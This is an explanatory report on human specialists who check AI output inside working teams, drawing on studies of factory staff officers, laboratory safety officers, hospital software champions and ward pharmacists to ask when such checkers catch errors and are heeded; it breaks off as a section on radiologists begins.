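# Specialists who check AI inside working teams: status, friction and effectiveness

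## What an AI-checking specialist does and why the position is awkward

A checking specialist works inside or beside a team and is assigned to question and verify the output of a machine, a model or colleagues. Hospitals, banks, armies and nuclear power stations have employed such people for decades. Demand for people who check AI is newer, and much of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Employment is growing in cleaning up these models' output and controlling its quality, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *AI is creating jobs as well as erasing them* (2026).

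A law firm's litigation team might draft its briefs with a language model that sometimes cites court decisions that do not exist. The firm therefore has one junior lawyer look up every citation before a brief goes to court and tell the partner in charge when a case is false or does not support the argument. The junior lawyer did not write the brief and cannot forbid the partner to file it, so the check works only if the partner takes the bad citation out. If the partner files anyway because the deadline is in an hour, the same work makes no difference.

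In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a public count of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide since then involving AI-fabricated material, though most involve people who represent themselves and have no junior lawyer to ask. The Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, now requires human review of every filing that uses AI (Henderson, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, 2026). The checker's rank has also become an issue, as the title of Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) shows.

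Ordinary users of an AI tool also check its output, or should, but only in passing while doing another job. A lawyer trying to finish a brief by five o'clock is poorly placed to look for problems that would delay it. Outside auditors have more distance, but they come at intervals, examine samples and records, and report to a board or regulator. They rarely see an output while someone can still change what happens next. Developers who test a system before release can repair it, which a checking specialist usually can't, but they never see the particular patient or brief it is later used for. The specialist sees live outputs and has to keep working with the colleagues whose work an objection has just disrupted.

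*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that organisations tend to fill oversight posts either with domain experts, who know the subject well enough to judge whether an output is right, or with people trained specifically to detect AI failures. A domain expert in such a post often uses the same system in their other work, so the roles of checker and user can overlap.

### Staff and line

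Management writers have long used the terms "line" and "staff", borrowed from armies, to describe the specialist's predicament. Line employees do the organisation's main work and give orders about it, while staff specialists advise them but usually cannot command them.

The sociologist Melville Dalton gave the classic account of relations between staff officers and line managers in *Conflicts between Staff and Line Managerial Officers* (1950), an article about American factories that he had observed from the inside. He found that the two groups quarrelled, contrary to the assumptions that staff officers would be content to advise without any authority over production and that line managers would welcome the advice and use it. He traced the quarrels to the staff officers' open ambition, their constant need to justify their existence, and the dependence of higher staff posts on the line's approval.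 Staff officers had to prove the worth of their posts by finding things to improve, which meant finding fault, and they then needed the goodwill of the people they had faulted to get promoted.

Differences in age and education made the friction worse. Staff officers tended to be younger and more formally educated than the line managers they advised, and a foreman with twenty years in the department probably resented taking instruction from a recent graduate. At one plant, which Dalton called Milo, staff also had the unofficial task of helping senior line executives learn of irregularities on the shop floor. This gave foremen another reason to resent them, since a foreman who let a staff officer look around could expect his boss to hear about any irregularities.

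Dalton's later book, *Men Who Manage* (1959), drew chiefly on four firms under invented names, from a factory with about 20,000 workers to a department store with some 400. He called the staff specialists "officially powerless experts" and found that middle and lower line managers evaded staff rules, while relations near the top were comparatively harmonious. A specialist who checks other people's work can therefore have the full support of the executives who created the post and still fail to win cooperation from the people who do the work.

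Dalton's evidence is open to question because he did the research alone, in a few mid-century workplaces, and regretted not investigating every problem equally thoroughly in every firm. A 1969 study by Belasco and Alutto, summarised in *Line & HR Conflict* (2012), suggested that the conflict was milder than earlier writers had assumed and different in kind, with moderate disagreement only about how much more say people should have in future decisions. Open conflict between staff and line is therefore not inevitable.

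The underlying bind does keep turning up, though. Provan, Dekker and Rae (2018), in *Benefactor or burden*, interviewed safety professionals at an energy company and found contradictions built into the job, between influence through relationships and formal authority, and between interpersonal skill and technical knowledge. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a 2023 interview study, describes the AI industry's version, as experienced by people who tried to get technology companies to take ethics into account. One of them, called Dave in the study, had started his company's AI ethics initiatives and later left. He said that ethics workers can face unreasonable pressure to make the decision themselves, or at least to "deliver the bad news to teams". Even people who agreed to take part hesitated to be recorded or quoted directly, especially if they still worked in the industry. The study concludes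 that companies place the risk on individuals when they could rely on an organisational process, which would give more consistent results.

An AI-checking specialist is in one respect worse off than the staff in Dalton's factories, because a staff engineer could offer the foreman a better way of doing something, while a checker mostly brings objections. Organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to make better decisions than human experts, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats this as a basic criticism of the idea of human oversight. The checker therefore also has to persuade a team that a person has found a mistake in a system that was expected to outperform people.

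Staff posts differ in how much power they carry. In the weakest arrangement, line managers may ignore the specialist's advice. In others, they must hear it before they decide, or must get the specialist's agreement. In some fields, such as quality standards, the specialist can give orders. A specialist whose agreement the manager needs has stop authority, the formal right to halt or delay an action until someone settles the objection. Safety staff on engineering sites often have it, and can withdraw a permit to work even when the schedule is tight and the client wants to go ahead.

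### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. People who show it also discount information that contradicts the machine, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to answer for the result. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). A doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing the wrong dose because the software suggested it, and an error of omission by overlooking a dangerous combination of drugs because no alert appeared. Researchers can measure errors of commission cleanly by counting the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then gave way to a wrong output, a method described in *Stuck on Suggestions*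 (2026), a study of AI in pathology.

The specialist is there partly to counter the team's automation bias, but is exposed to the same bias. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of experiments found that people made more errors from this bias when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and the general public, infers that a more accurate system makes the bias more likely, which goes slightly beyond a comparison of steady with fluctuating accuracy. The practical worry is still sound, because someone who has just read five hundred good outputs in a row is probably not looking very hard at the next one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with monitoring, the part of the work they do worst, a point *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) restates.

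### Three steps that must all succeed

A checking specialist can prevent a mistake only if the specialist detects it, the team heeds the warning, and the action can still be changed.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong. The overseer can miss those cues because of a badly designed screen, too little time, poor training or flagging attention. Some errors are also harder to spot than others. Anyone can catch a made-up court case by looking it up, but Hicks notes that AI also produces arguments that quietly hurt the client, and it takes a good lawyer to notice those. Serious checking therefore takes up the time of experienced employees with proven judgement, which *The Verification Shift* (2026) says tempts firms to give the work to someone junior or turn it into a routine click. It adds that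 reviewers rewarded mainly for speed will tend to approve work without properly checking it.

One countermeasure with fairly good support is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's, which reduces their reliance on it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* reports from earlier experiments that people also like and trust this design less than designs that let them rely on the machine. A specialist who insists on it therefore improves accuracy by imposing a step that colleagues dislike.

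Dalton's factories are relevant to the second step, which is whether the team heeds the specialist. A team has heeded the specialist if the objection changes a decision or an action, or at least forces a reasoned reply. Specialists are sidelined when they keep the post but colleagues bypass them, tell them too late, outrank them or strip them of resources. False alarms cause much of this sidelining without any ill will, because people stop using a source, whether a machine or a person, after many false alarms. It may also matter whether colleagues think the specialist believes the objection or is only playing a part.

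A correct warning must also come in time. It is worth little after a partner has filed the brief, and even less after a nurse has given the drug. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* adopts a test from earlier work, under which an overseer is effective only with causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power means the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. An overseer who can switch the system off has this power directly, but a staff specialist has it only through other people's consent, so whether they heed the warning has to be treated as a separate step for this role.

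An invented example shows how the losses build up. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. The specialist catches 6 of the wrong ones (60%) but also wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 right ones (5%). The team therefore receives about 56 warnings, of which roughly one in nine is right. If it acts on half of the true warnings and half of the false ones, always in time, it corrects 3 errors and 7 remain. If the developers had instead halved the system's error rate, 5 errors would remain even without a checker.

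The number of errors that remain is *E* × (1 − *d* × *h* × *t*), where *E* is the initial number of errors, *d* is the share that the specialist detects, *h* is the share of warnings that the team heeds and *t* is the share of heeded warnings that arrive in time. In this example, 10 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 1) = 7 errors remain. The examples below change one value at a time, again with invented numbers.

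| Arrangement | Errors left |
|---|---|
| Specialist catches 60%, team heeds half, always in time | 7 |
| The same, but a third of the heeded warnings come too late | 8 |
| Specialist catches every error, team heeds half, always in time | 5 |
| No specialist, system's error rate halved | 5 |
| Specialist as in the first row, and error rate halved | 3.5 |

If the team ignores half the warnings, even a specialist who catches every error only matches the repair. With the original catch rate of 60%, the team would have to act on five warnings in six to do as well, while knowing that eight in nine are false. In the first row, false warnings also make the team stop to deal with about 25 outputs that were fine.

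In the last row of the table, where the developers have halved the error rate, the specialist catches only 3 errors but still raises about 50 false alarms, so just one warning in eighteen is right. Repairing the system therefore makes the specialist's warnings harder to believe. But combining the repair with the specialist leaves the fewest errors of any arrangement in the table, which is a good reason to want both.

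This arithmetic is not evidence about real organisations. It treats all errors as equally serious, although a good specialist might catch the worst ones first, and it leaves out what each arrangement costs. Halving an error rate may be cheap or too expensive to be practical, or nobody may yet know how to do it.

### Heeded or sidelined, and substitution

There are two main questions about the role. The first is when teams heed a checking specialist and when they sideline one. The second is whether organisations create or keep the post instead of repairing the system whose errors it exists to catch, for instance because a salary costs less than the engineering. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies of human oversight for government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice, a view that *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites as the institutional side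 of automation bias. If he is right, a checker can make a bad system easier to keep. This has some urgency now that European Union law includes a duty to assign people to oversee certain AI systems.

Employing a checker does not by itself prove that an organisation is substituting checking for repair. Somebody has to catch errors while engineers work on fixes, and some faults have no known repair. An organisation warrants suspicion when it knows of a fault it could afford to fix, leaves it alone and points to the checker when anyone complains.

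Direct evidence on either question is thin. Few researchers have watched AI checkers at work inside teams, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* finds mixed results for human oversight in general. Much of the evidence therefore comes from comparable roles, such as radiation safety officers, ward pharmacists, bank employees who test financial models, and engineers who advise the operators of nuclear reactors. Like AI checkers, these people have to object to colleagues they mostly cannot command, but what they check is often quite different. A radiation safety officer can check a laboratory against written limits on an occasional visit, while an AI system may produce thousands of plausible answers in a day. Experience in these roles is therefore a better guide to which checkers colleagues listen to than to how many errors a person can catch.

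## Radiation and biosafety officers in university laboratories

*To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) studied two groups of safety specialists who oversaw scientists at a large American research university, given the pseudonym Eastern. The scientists grumbled about both groups but complained to management about only one, and that group lost control of much of its work. To find out why, Huising shadowed both groups five days a week for four months, then several days a month for another 22 months, and conducted 61 interviews.

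Biosafety officers oversaw viruses, toxins and other biological material. Radiation officers, whose professional title is health physicist, oversaw radioactive isotopes. The two groups had much the same mandate and level of training, and each handled licensing for its own materials. They had 71 laboratories in common, so Huising could compare how the same scientists treated each group.

### Who did the chores

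The groups differed over "scut work", hospital slang for menial tasks that someone less qualified could do. The radiation officers did this work themselves, although some might hold doctorates in nuclear medicine. They delivered supplies, collected waste, calibrated Geiger counters, took wipe samples from floors and sinks, and checked sink traps under benches. They also inspected each laboratory at least once every two weeks.

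The biosafety officers passed the scut work on to others. Contractors collected the used needles, the facilities department looked after the eyewash stations, and the laboratories treated their own liquid waste. The officers read research protocols, kept up with the science and advised professors, and they rarely entered a laboratory except for the annual inspection and training. Huising traces this arrangement to the preferences of the people who founded the groups, in 1949 and 1977; neither the law nor the workload required it.

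For decades the choice seemed to make no difference. Then the US Environmental Protection Agency inspected Eastern, and the university agreed to set up a formal management system. Scientists could now complain to the new coordinators and managers. The radiation officers settled, within the laboratories, all seven complaints about their work, while the biosafety officers settled two out of thirteen. The other eleven went up to managers, who made the biosafety officers write down their procedures and then let academic departments take over much of the oversight. The managers also gave the disposal of biologically contaminated needles and glass to the radiation officers, who asked for and got more staff and money in return.

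These figures count complaints, not violations. Huising describes scientists trying to follow the radiation officers' instructions and contesting those of the biosafety officers, but recorded accidents and failures did not differ between the two approaches before the reform. Her study is therefore much better evidence about which officers kept their authority than about which made laboratories safer.

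### How chores turned into authority

The radiation officers learned things from being around the laboratories that no protocol contained. One who had worked at Eastern for 40 years said that he watched for tense laboratories and visited them more often, because people close to a discovery or a publication make mistakes. Officers also learned which researchers they had to threaten and which they only had to tease in front of colleagues. The biosafety officers knew the science but not the daily routine. One of them gave a student the wrong answer about where to put a needle contaminated with both blood and isotopes, which is an ordinary problem at the bench.

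Because the radiation officers knew the work, they could do useful favours. The most senior of them climbed into a vent room to change filthy exhaust filters because an outside contractor would have taken days. At a meeting about moving several laboratories, the department spent 70 minutes learning that it would have to hire expensive outsiders to handle the chemical and biological material. The radiation officer then took under five minutes to promise that his group would pack and move everything radioactive if the laboratories stopped using it two days before the move. A professor and the department's administrator thanked him afterwards, and the professor later became supportive of the officer's work in his own laboratory.

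Familiarity also changed how the officers corrected people. A radiation officer who found a contaminated needle in the wrong container listened to a researcher complain about the training, told her to sort out the waste, and had the laboratory retrained within a week, all without managers hearing about it. The biosafety officers formally reprimanded researchers for similar mistakes at the annual inspection. Researchers who had not known which bin to use were angry and went to the managers.

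Radiation and biosafety officers both made a rule that laboratory doors must stay shut, which offers the clearest comparison between them. Researchers hated the rule, and one said that she and her colleagues would have to get up about 40 times a day. The radiation officer sympathised but insisted, and over the next two days he kept putting his head round the door to wave at them. The biosafety officers did not know how unpopular their version was until the coordinators asked which regulation required it. No regulation did, since the officers had relied on their professional judgement, and the university dropped the rule. Complaints about the radiation officers' version never reached a manager.

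The radiation officers were probably welcome in good part because they mostly kept news of irregularities inside the laboratory, unlike the staff officers whom Dalton's foremen resented.

Whether scientists obey a rule depends on what the hazard threatens as well as on whether they like the person asking. *Co-opting regulation*, a seventeen-month ethnography of a bioscience laboratory, found that they followed a rule consistently when the hazard threatened their experiments and their relations with colleagues as well as people's bodies and the environment. If it threatened only bodies and the environment, they treated the rule as discretionary. They also made their own rules for unregulated threats to their experiments, and these carried about as much authority as the official ones. Teams will therefore accept a specialist's objection more readily when it also protects their own work.

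### Reasons for caution

Huising's comparison is unusually well matched, but the two hazards differed. Spilled isotopes are mostly easy to find and decay over time, while biological material multiplies and some of its dangers are unknown. She argues that this greater uncertainty could have strengthened the biosafety officers' position. It might equally have weakened it, because a radiation officer with a Geiger counter can show a researcher on the spot that a container is contaminated.

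Both groups also had formal power behind them, since a laboratory needed a licence to work with the materials they oversaw. Because both had this power, it does not explain why one group did better, and the study does not show whether doing chores would win obedience for someone without it. Many people who check AI may be in that position.

Some practitioners doubt that the lesson is practical. At a journal club run by the American Chemical Society's health and safety division, one discussion group called the paper good in theory but not in reality (DCHAS, *Scut Work and Safety Roles in the Lab*, 2020). Other participants pointed out that graduate students do much of their laboratory work outside office hours, when safety staff have gone home.

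Safety officers have less power than their formal authority suggests. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a biosafety officer with 28 years' experience recalls learning as a student that the people who could shut a laboratory in theory were not the ones who could do it in practice. Tenured professors often got more leniency. Safety officers learned to act through a committee so that decisions did not seem to come from one person.

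Eastern ran into the same difficulty when it tried to write down its penalties. Huising's related study of that effort, excerpted in DCHAS's *Constructing Consequences for non-compliance*, draws on fieldwork from 2001 to 2007. The planning committee agonised over who would tell professors that their laboratories were dirty. It gave legal responsibility to the professors and the academic hierarchy above them, and exempted the safety staff. The penalties for very serious incidents went as far as closing a laboratory. For minor incidents, whoever noticed the problem was supposed to speak to the person responsible, and nobody would record it outside official inspections. Very few cases progressed to heavier penalties.

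Many of the recurring faults were things like broken fume-hood sashes and eyewash stations. The professor was accountable for these but could not repair them, and the facilities office, which could, was notoriously behind. More checking would not solve this, because an inspector could presumably report the same eyewash station every six months without anyone fixing it.

### Paperwork in industry

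Routine work can take safety professionals in industry away from the hazards. For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and an embedded researcher spent more than 240 hours observing in the field. They sorted what they saw into four kinds of safety work. As defined in *smoke screen safety*, a blog post that rejects the scheme, social work affirms that safety matters, demonstrated work proves it to outsiders, administrative work sets and follows rules, and physical work changes the workplace itself. The professionals concentrated on the first three. They often could not say what a task was for, and the study found an absence of work directed at reducing the risks to workers.

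Rae and Provan (2019) argue in *Safety work versus the safety of work* that activities carried out in the name of safety are primarily a performance, which may help to prevent injuries but also has other purposes. Regulation can encourage this kind of performance. The Safety and Health Innovation Network's research review, *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), reports that one study found regulation made managers keener to demonstrate compliance, and that they then expected their safety staff to protect the organisation from prosecution.

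It is hard to estimate how much time this takes. In Safety Labs by Slice's interview *What Is the Role of a Safety Professional?*, Provan said that safety professionals should start each week with half their time free to walk around and find out what is going on. Most of the professionals he tells this to call it a pipe dream, because meetings fill all 40 hours. One senior safety professional told him that the most valuable part of the job was about 20 hours a week of conversations, which the organisation didn't see, though it did notice when a report was a day late. These are impressions rather than logged hours, but they fit the observational study.

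The radiation officers' chores were as dull as paperwork, but collecting waste put them beside the people and the hazard, whereas writing a report about waste collection would have kept them at a desk. Any organisation that wants to copy them should consider where a routine task takes the specialist, because a task doesn't help merely by being dull.

### What closeness costs

After the Columbia space shuttle accident, the safety researcher David Woods worked on how NASA should design its safety organisation. Provan recounts in the interview that Woods concluded safety staff need to take part in operational decisions but stay independent enough to avoid adopting the group's way of thinking. Safety professionals feel this tension themselves, and Provan and colleagues, in their earlier interviews about professional identity, described it as a choice between being "native or independent".

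Provan's own advice shows how the two can conflict. He imagines a project that has met nine of the ten criteria for approval. He would sign if the unmet criterion were not a serious risk and a delay would wreck the budget, and he says that such flexibility makes a safety professional more powerful. This is sensible in a single case, but the specialist gains that influence by approving a project that falls short, and one who does so regularly may become a poor judge of which unmet criteria are harmless.

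The radiation officers let a coffee cup in the bin pass with little fuss, but they kept the door rule and made the two-day stoppage a condition of their help. They did give up openness. Huising reports one officer's explanation that if you fix a problem on the spot, there is no record and "no one outside the laboratory knows about the problem". Researchers had argued that shut doors might be more dangerous, because people carrying chemicals would have to keep opening them. Managers re-examined the biosafety officers' door rule but never the radiation officers' one, so if the researchers were right, the better-liked specialists kept a bad rule in place.

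Distance did not protect the biosafety officers' independence either, since managers ended up rewriting their procedures. It also matters whom the specialist is close to. The radiation officers were close to the people at the bench, which shielded them from managers. The industrial safety professionals were closely aligned with line management, whose objectives took priority when they conflicted with the professionals' advice. Closeness to the people doing the work therefore seems to give specialists influence, and at Eastern the drawback was secrecy more than laxity. This conclusion is tentative because Huising did not test whether the radiation officers overlooked more than a stranger would have.

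### Checking AI output

Much of the radiation officers' method would suit someone who checks AI output. In the law firm described earlier, the junior lawyer could take on the tiresome work of formatting citations and finding replacements for the bad ones. The lawyer would then see drafts early, learn which partners cut corners before a deadline, and be able to offer a usable case when objecting to a bad citation. A partner has professional reasons to care about a false citation, much as a scientist cares about a contaminated experiment. It will be harder to get anyone to act on an error that harms only people outside the team.

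Radiation officers' methods of detection transfer poorly to checking AI. A Geiger counter gives the same reading whether or not the officer likes the people in the laboratory, but someone checking a plausible legal argument or medical summary often has no such instrument and must rely on judgement, which friendship and automation bias can both impair. Friendship with the team is therefore a greater risk for someone who checks AI than for a radiation officer, and the case for letting an outsider recheck a sample of the work is stronger.

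Quiet correction is also riskier with AI, because a fault in a model can turn up in every team that uses it, whereas a needle in the wrong bin is mostly one laboratory's problem. If each checker corrects the output without telling anyone, the developers never learn about the fault, and the organisation goes on needing checkers. Checkers can still raise a mistake with a colleague in private to spare them embarrassment, as long as the error goes into a log that the developers read.

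## Ward pharmacists and champions of clinical decision-support software

The radiation officers at Eastern gained influence by being around while the scientists worked. Two hospital roles also place someone among doctors and nurses, and both need their colleagues' goodwill. They are easy to confuse, but they have different aims. A champion promotes a new computer system and helps colleagues use it, and has succeeded when they do. A pharmacist who joins the doctors on their ward rounds checks the drugs they are about to prescribe, and succeeds by stopping bad prescriptions before they reach the patient.

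Champions in hospitals often work on either computerised ordering or clinical decision support software. With computerised ordering, doctors type prescriptions and test requests that they used to write on paper. Clinical decision support gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a patient, such as a warning that a new drug interacts badly with one the patient already takes.

### What champions achieve

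Joan Ash, who studies computing in medicine, and three colleagues investigated why computerised ordering succeeds. They visited a teaching hospital in Virginia, a veterans' health system in Washington and a non-profit hospital in California. In a 2003 article they argued that much depends on "special people", meaning administrative leaders, clinical leaders and the support staff who deal directly with users. They divided the clinical leaders into champions, opinion leaders and "curmudgeons", who were vocal sceptics of the system.

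Their project is one of 42 in *What is the extent of research on the characteristics, behaviors, and impacts*, a scoping review of work on champions of health information technology. Several of the 42 are case studies of one or a few sites. Al-Qirim wrote two of them, about remote consultations in one or two hospital departments in New Zealand, and stressed the importance of a champion. Such studies are weak evidence that champions make a difference. If a department had an enthusiast and its new system succeeded, nobody can tell whether it would have succeeded without one, and enthusiasts may be more likely to come forward for projects that were going to work anyway.

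The 2024 systematic review *The role of champions in the implementation of technology in healthcare services* combines qualitative and quantitative studies and has some of the same problems. One Canadian study in it had 16 participants, two of them nurse champions. An Australian study, by Bail and colleagues, gathered 152 interviews and survey responses about a new electronic bedside nursing chart. The hospital had trained eight nurses as "super-users", who know a system well and help others with it, but six of them moved off the ward during the four weeks when the chart was being introduced. Ordinary rota changes could have caused this without anyone meaning to sideline them.

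The most persuasive case comes from a trial of software tools for preventing heart disease in community health centres. At one centre that significantly increased its guideline-recommended prescribing of statins to patients with diabetes, the champion was the medical director. She had argued for joining the trial, ran several training sessions, used the tools consistently herself and had a former nurse build them into the training of new staff. *Lessons learned about the effective operationalization of champions as an implementation strategy*, an evaluation of how the trial worked in practice, attributes the improvement mainly to her efforts, her position and staff's trust in her.

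Prescribing in line with guidelines is a better measure than how often people open the software, because statins prevent heart attacks. But unlike most champions, a medical director is the boss of the people she is trying to persuade. The evaluation also explains a success after the fact. Together, these studies make it plausible that champions get people to use the systems, but they are poor evidence that champions make patients healthier.

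### Whether a champion can also be a sceptic

Some recent guidance gives the champion both jobs. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 consensus opinion, calls for the physician champion to keep reporting on an AI tool after launch, describing how it affects decisions and teamwork and watching for problems such as alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alerts after seeing too many. It also makes the champion the front-line monitor of how the tool behaves over time.

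The champion is arguably well placed to check the software, because they know its quirks and hear colleagues' complaints. Colleagues may also be more willing to believe a champion who admits to a fault, since the champion has something to lose by admitting it.

Dalton's staff officers had to find faults to justify their posts, but a champion has to avoid finding them, or at least has every reason to call them teething problems. A medical director who argued for a project and trained everyone to use it would find it hard to announce a year later that it should stop. Ash's scheme seems wiser because it separates the champion from the curmudgeon. However, the curmudgeon has no assigned duty to check anything, and colleagues will soon stop listening to one who objects to everything.

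A hospital could have the champion collect reports of problems while someone else decides how to respond. It can also make some of these decisions before the champion's reputation is at stake. The emergency medicine guidance describes "silent deployment", in which a high-risk tool runs in the live patient record with its outputs hidden, so staff can measure its performance before any clinician relies on it. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that some health systems now design an AI tool's "kill switch" before launch. If the hospital agrees in advance on what would trigger the switch, the champion doesn't have to volunteer to end the project.

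### A pharmacist on the intensive-care round

Evidence for the pharmacist is much stronger, because researchers measured harm to patients. For *Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events* (1999), Leape, Cullen and colleagues had a senior pharmacist join the rounds of a medical intensive care unit in a large teaching hospital, stay in the unit for the rest of the morning to answer questions, and be on call for the rest of the day.

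The researchers counted preventable adverse drug events caused by ordering errors, meaning injuries that a better prescription would have avoided. They reviewed the records of 75 randomly chosen patients from before the pharmacist joined rounds and 75 from after. For comparison, they reviewed 50 patients from the earlier period and 75 from the later one in a coronary care unit at the same hospital, where no pharmacist joined rounds.

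| Preventable events per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care unit with rounding pharmacist | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| Coronary care unit without one | 10.9 | 12.4 |

The rate in the pharmacist's unit fell by 66%. The doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations about drug orders (99%).

This was one unit in one hospital, and its patients differed from those in coronary care. The researchers chose which records to read at random, but the pharmacist was not randomly assigned to a unit. The two periods were more than a year apart, so other things could have changed. The acceptance figure depends on the pharmacists' own records, and a doctor can accept bad advice. Still, a two-thirds fall in preventable injuries would be hard to explain if much of the advice had been bad.

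If doctors heeded 99% of the advice and it always came in time, the formula in the first section implies that a pharmacist had to detect about two-thirds of the harmful errors to produce a 66% fall. This estimate is probably too simple, because a doctor with a pharmacist nearby may ask before ordering and so avoid the error.

The study largely changed when and where pharmacists checked prescriptions, not whether they checked them. Hospital pharmacists already reviewed prescriptions, as Leape explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals Could Dramatically Cut Mistakes* (2000), but generally after the doctor had placed the order. This makes the result especially useful to anyone designing a checker's job.

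Later studies found similar results. When pharmacists joined the rounds on general medical wards at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit in autumn 2000, preventable drug harm was 78% lower, according to Relias Media's *Study confirms importance of hands-on patient care*. But the ward with the rounding pharmacist had two pharmacy staff and the comparison ward had one, so some of the benefit may have come from the additional staff member. Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues, in *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit*, tested the approach in the Netherlands because the earlier evidence was mostly North American and Dutch healthcare works differently. Prescribing errors and the harm from them fell there too.

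### What the pooled studies add

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, extend the finding to deaths. They report odds ratios, where a ratio below 1 means the event was less likely with a pharmacist on the team.

Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2019), in *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Pharmacist Participation in Multidisciplinary Critical Care Teams*, pooled 14 studies and found an odds ratio of 0.78 for death and 0.26 for preventable drug harm. Patients in mixed intensive care units also left 1.33 days sooner on average. Imam, Almurayeh and colleagues (2025), in *Critical care pharmacists in intensive care units*, covered 16 studies and 37,925 patients. They found an odds ratio of 0.72 for death (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.92) and 0.39 for drug harm of all kinds. If 20 patients in 100 would otherwise have died, an odds ratio of 0.72 means about 15 would die with a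 pharmacist on the team.

That is a surprisingly large effect for one extra person on a ward round, and there are reasons to discount it. Imam and colleagues found that results differed notably between the studies, although their conclusion held when they varied the analysis. Their references include studies of pharmacists who adjusted antibiotic doses or managed pain and sedation, which goes well beyond checking a doctor's decisions.

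One of the 2019 results is also suspicious, because drug harm that the researchers classed as *not* preventable fell too, with an odds ratio of 0.47. Catching prescribing errors should have little effect on harm that no better prescription could have avoided. Perhaps pharmacists steered doctors towards gentler drugs, or perhaps the units with pharmacists were better run in other ways. If the second explanation is right, the figures for deaths also overstate the pharmacists' effect.

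The profession has mostly moved from asking whether pharmacists should join critical care teams to working out how. *Consensus recommendations for the integration of critical care pharmacists* (2025) presents ten statements that an expert panel agreed on, with guidance on carrying them out and ways to measure the results.

### Why doctors take the advice

A pharmacist who joins the ward round can object to a prescription before the doctor signs it and a nurse prepares the drug, when changing it takes a few seconds. An hour later, the same objection requires a phone call, and the doctor has to cancel the order and admit it was wrong.

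Joining ward rounds also helps pharmacists get their advice accepted. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions*, a 2026 review, describes a Taiwanese teaching hospital where pharmacists joined the daily rounds and discussed patients on intravenous antibiotics with their doctors. Doctors accepted 89% of these recommendations, compared with 65% in the period when the hospital's pharmacists gave their advice in writing. This is close to a direct test of spoken against written advice, but the timing of the advice also differed, since written advice could not be part of the doctors' discussion.

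Pharmacists also offer a remedy when they object to an order. The 366 recommendations in the 1999 study were suggested changes to an order, so a doctor who agreed knew at once what to do. Doctors also lose little face by deferring to pharmacists about drugs, because both sides accept that pharmacists are the experts on them. Leape told the Gazette that doctors spend 5% of their time thinking about drugs and pharmacists spend all of it, though this was a quip rather than a measurement. The radiation officers had to earn some of this standing by collecting waste.

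Automated drug alerts do much worse, and clinicians routinely override them. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, lists the ways technically sound tools fail in practice: they come too late, interrupt at the wrong moment, fire so often that clinicians stop noticing them, or point out a risk without suggesting what to do about it. The rounding pharmacist avoids nearly all of these faults. The 366 recommendations were spread over about 280 days, little more than one a day for the whole unit.

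Many overrides are correct, so comparing the 99% with an override rate doesn't show that doctors trust people and ignore machines. A doctor who has already considered a drug interaction and decided to accept it should dismiss the alert, which appears because the software usually can't detect that decision. A pharmacist can recognise the decision and say nothing, and this may account for a large part of the pharmacist's advantage.

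A pharmacist can work this way only if there is a ward round to join. Leape conceded that in some hospitals, especially smaller ones, doctors see their patients individually whenever their schedules allow, so the pharmacist has no team to accompany. He thought careful scheduling could solve this. The same problem will be common with AI, because people often read its output alone and at no fixed time. An organisation that wants its AI checker to have a pharmacist's influence may first have to set a time for the team to make decisions together.

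### A cheap alternative to better software

The pharmacist's success is also relevant to whether organisations use checkers instead of fixing the systems that allow errors. An earlier study by Leape at Brigham and Women's Hospital had shown that errors fell with computerised ordering, which can check a prescription against the patient's allergies and other drugs. Leape told the Gazette that many hospitals were years away from having such a system, but that "any hospital can put a pharmacist on the floor tomorrow if it wants." He described a pharmacist on rounds as a low-cost alternative.

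Leape openly recommended pharmacists as a substitute for the software. This was good advice, because hospitals could not buy the software quickly and patients were being injured in the meantime. He also thought that the pharmacist could do things the computer could not, such as judging whether to give a drug by mouth or by injection, or whether a different drug would be better. He saw the change as a redesign of the system rather than a way of telling doctors to be more careful.

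The pharmacist would do the same work in a hospital that could afford the software but kept putting it off, so finding out whether a post is a substitute requires looking at the budget and the repair plans, not just observing the checker.

### Radiologists who questioned the AI

A doctor who disagrees with a pharmacist can ask why, but many AI tools don't explain their results. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) show what difference this makes in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, a field study of radiologists in three departments of a major American hospital. The departments used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and determine the age of a patient's bones.

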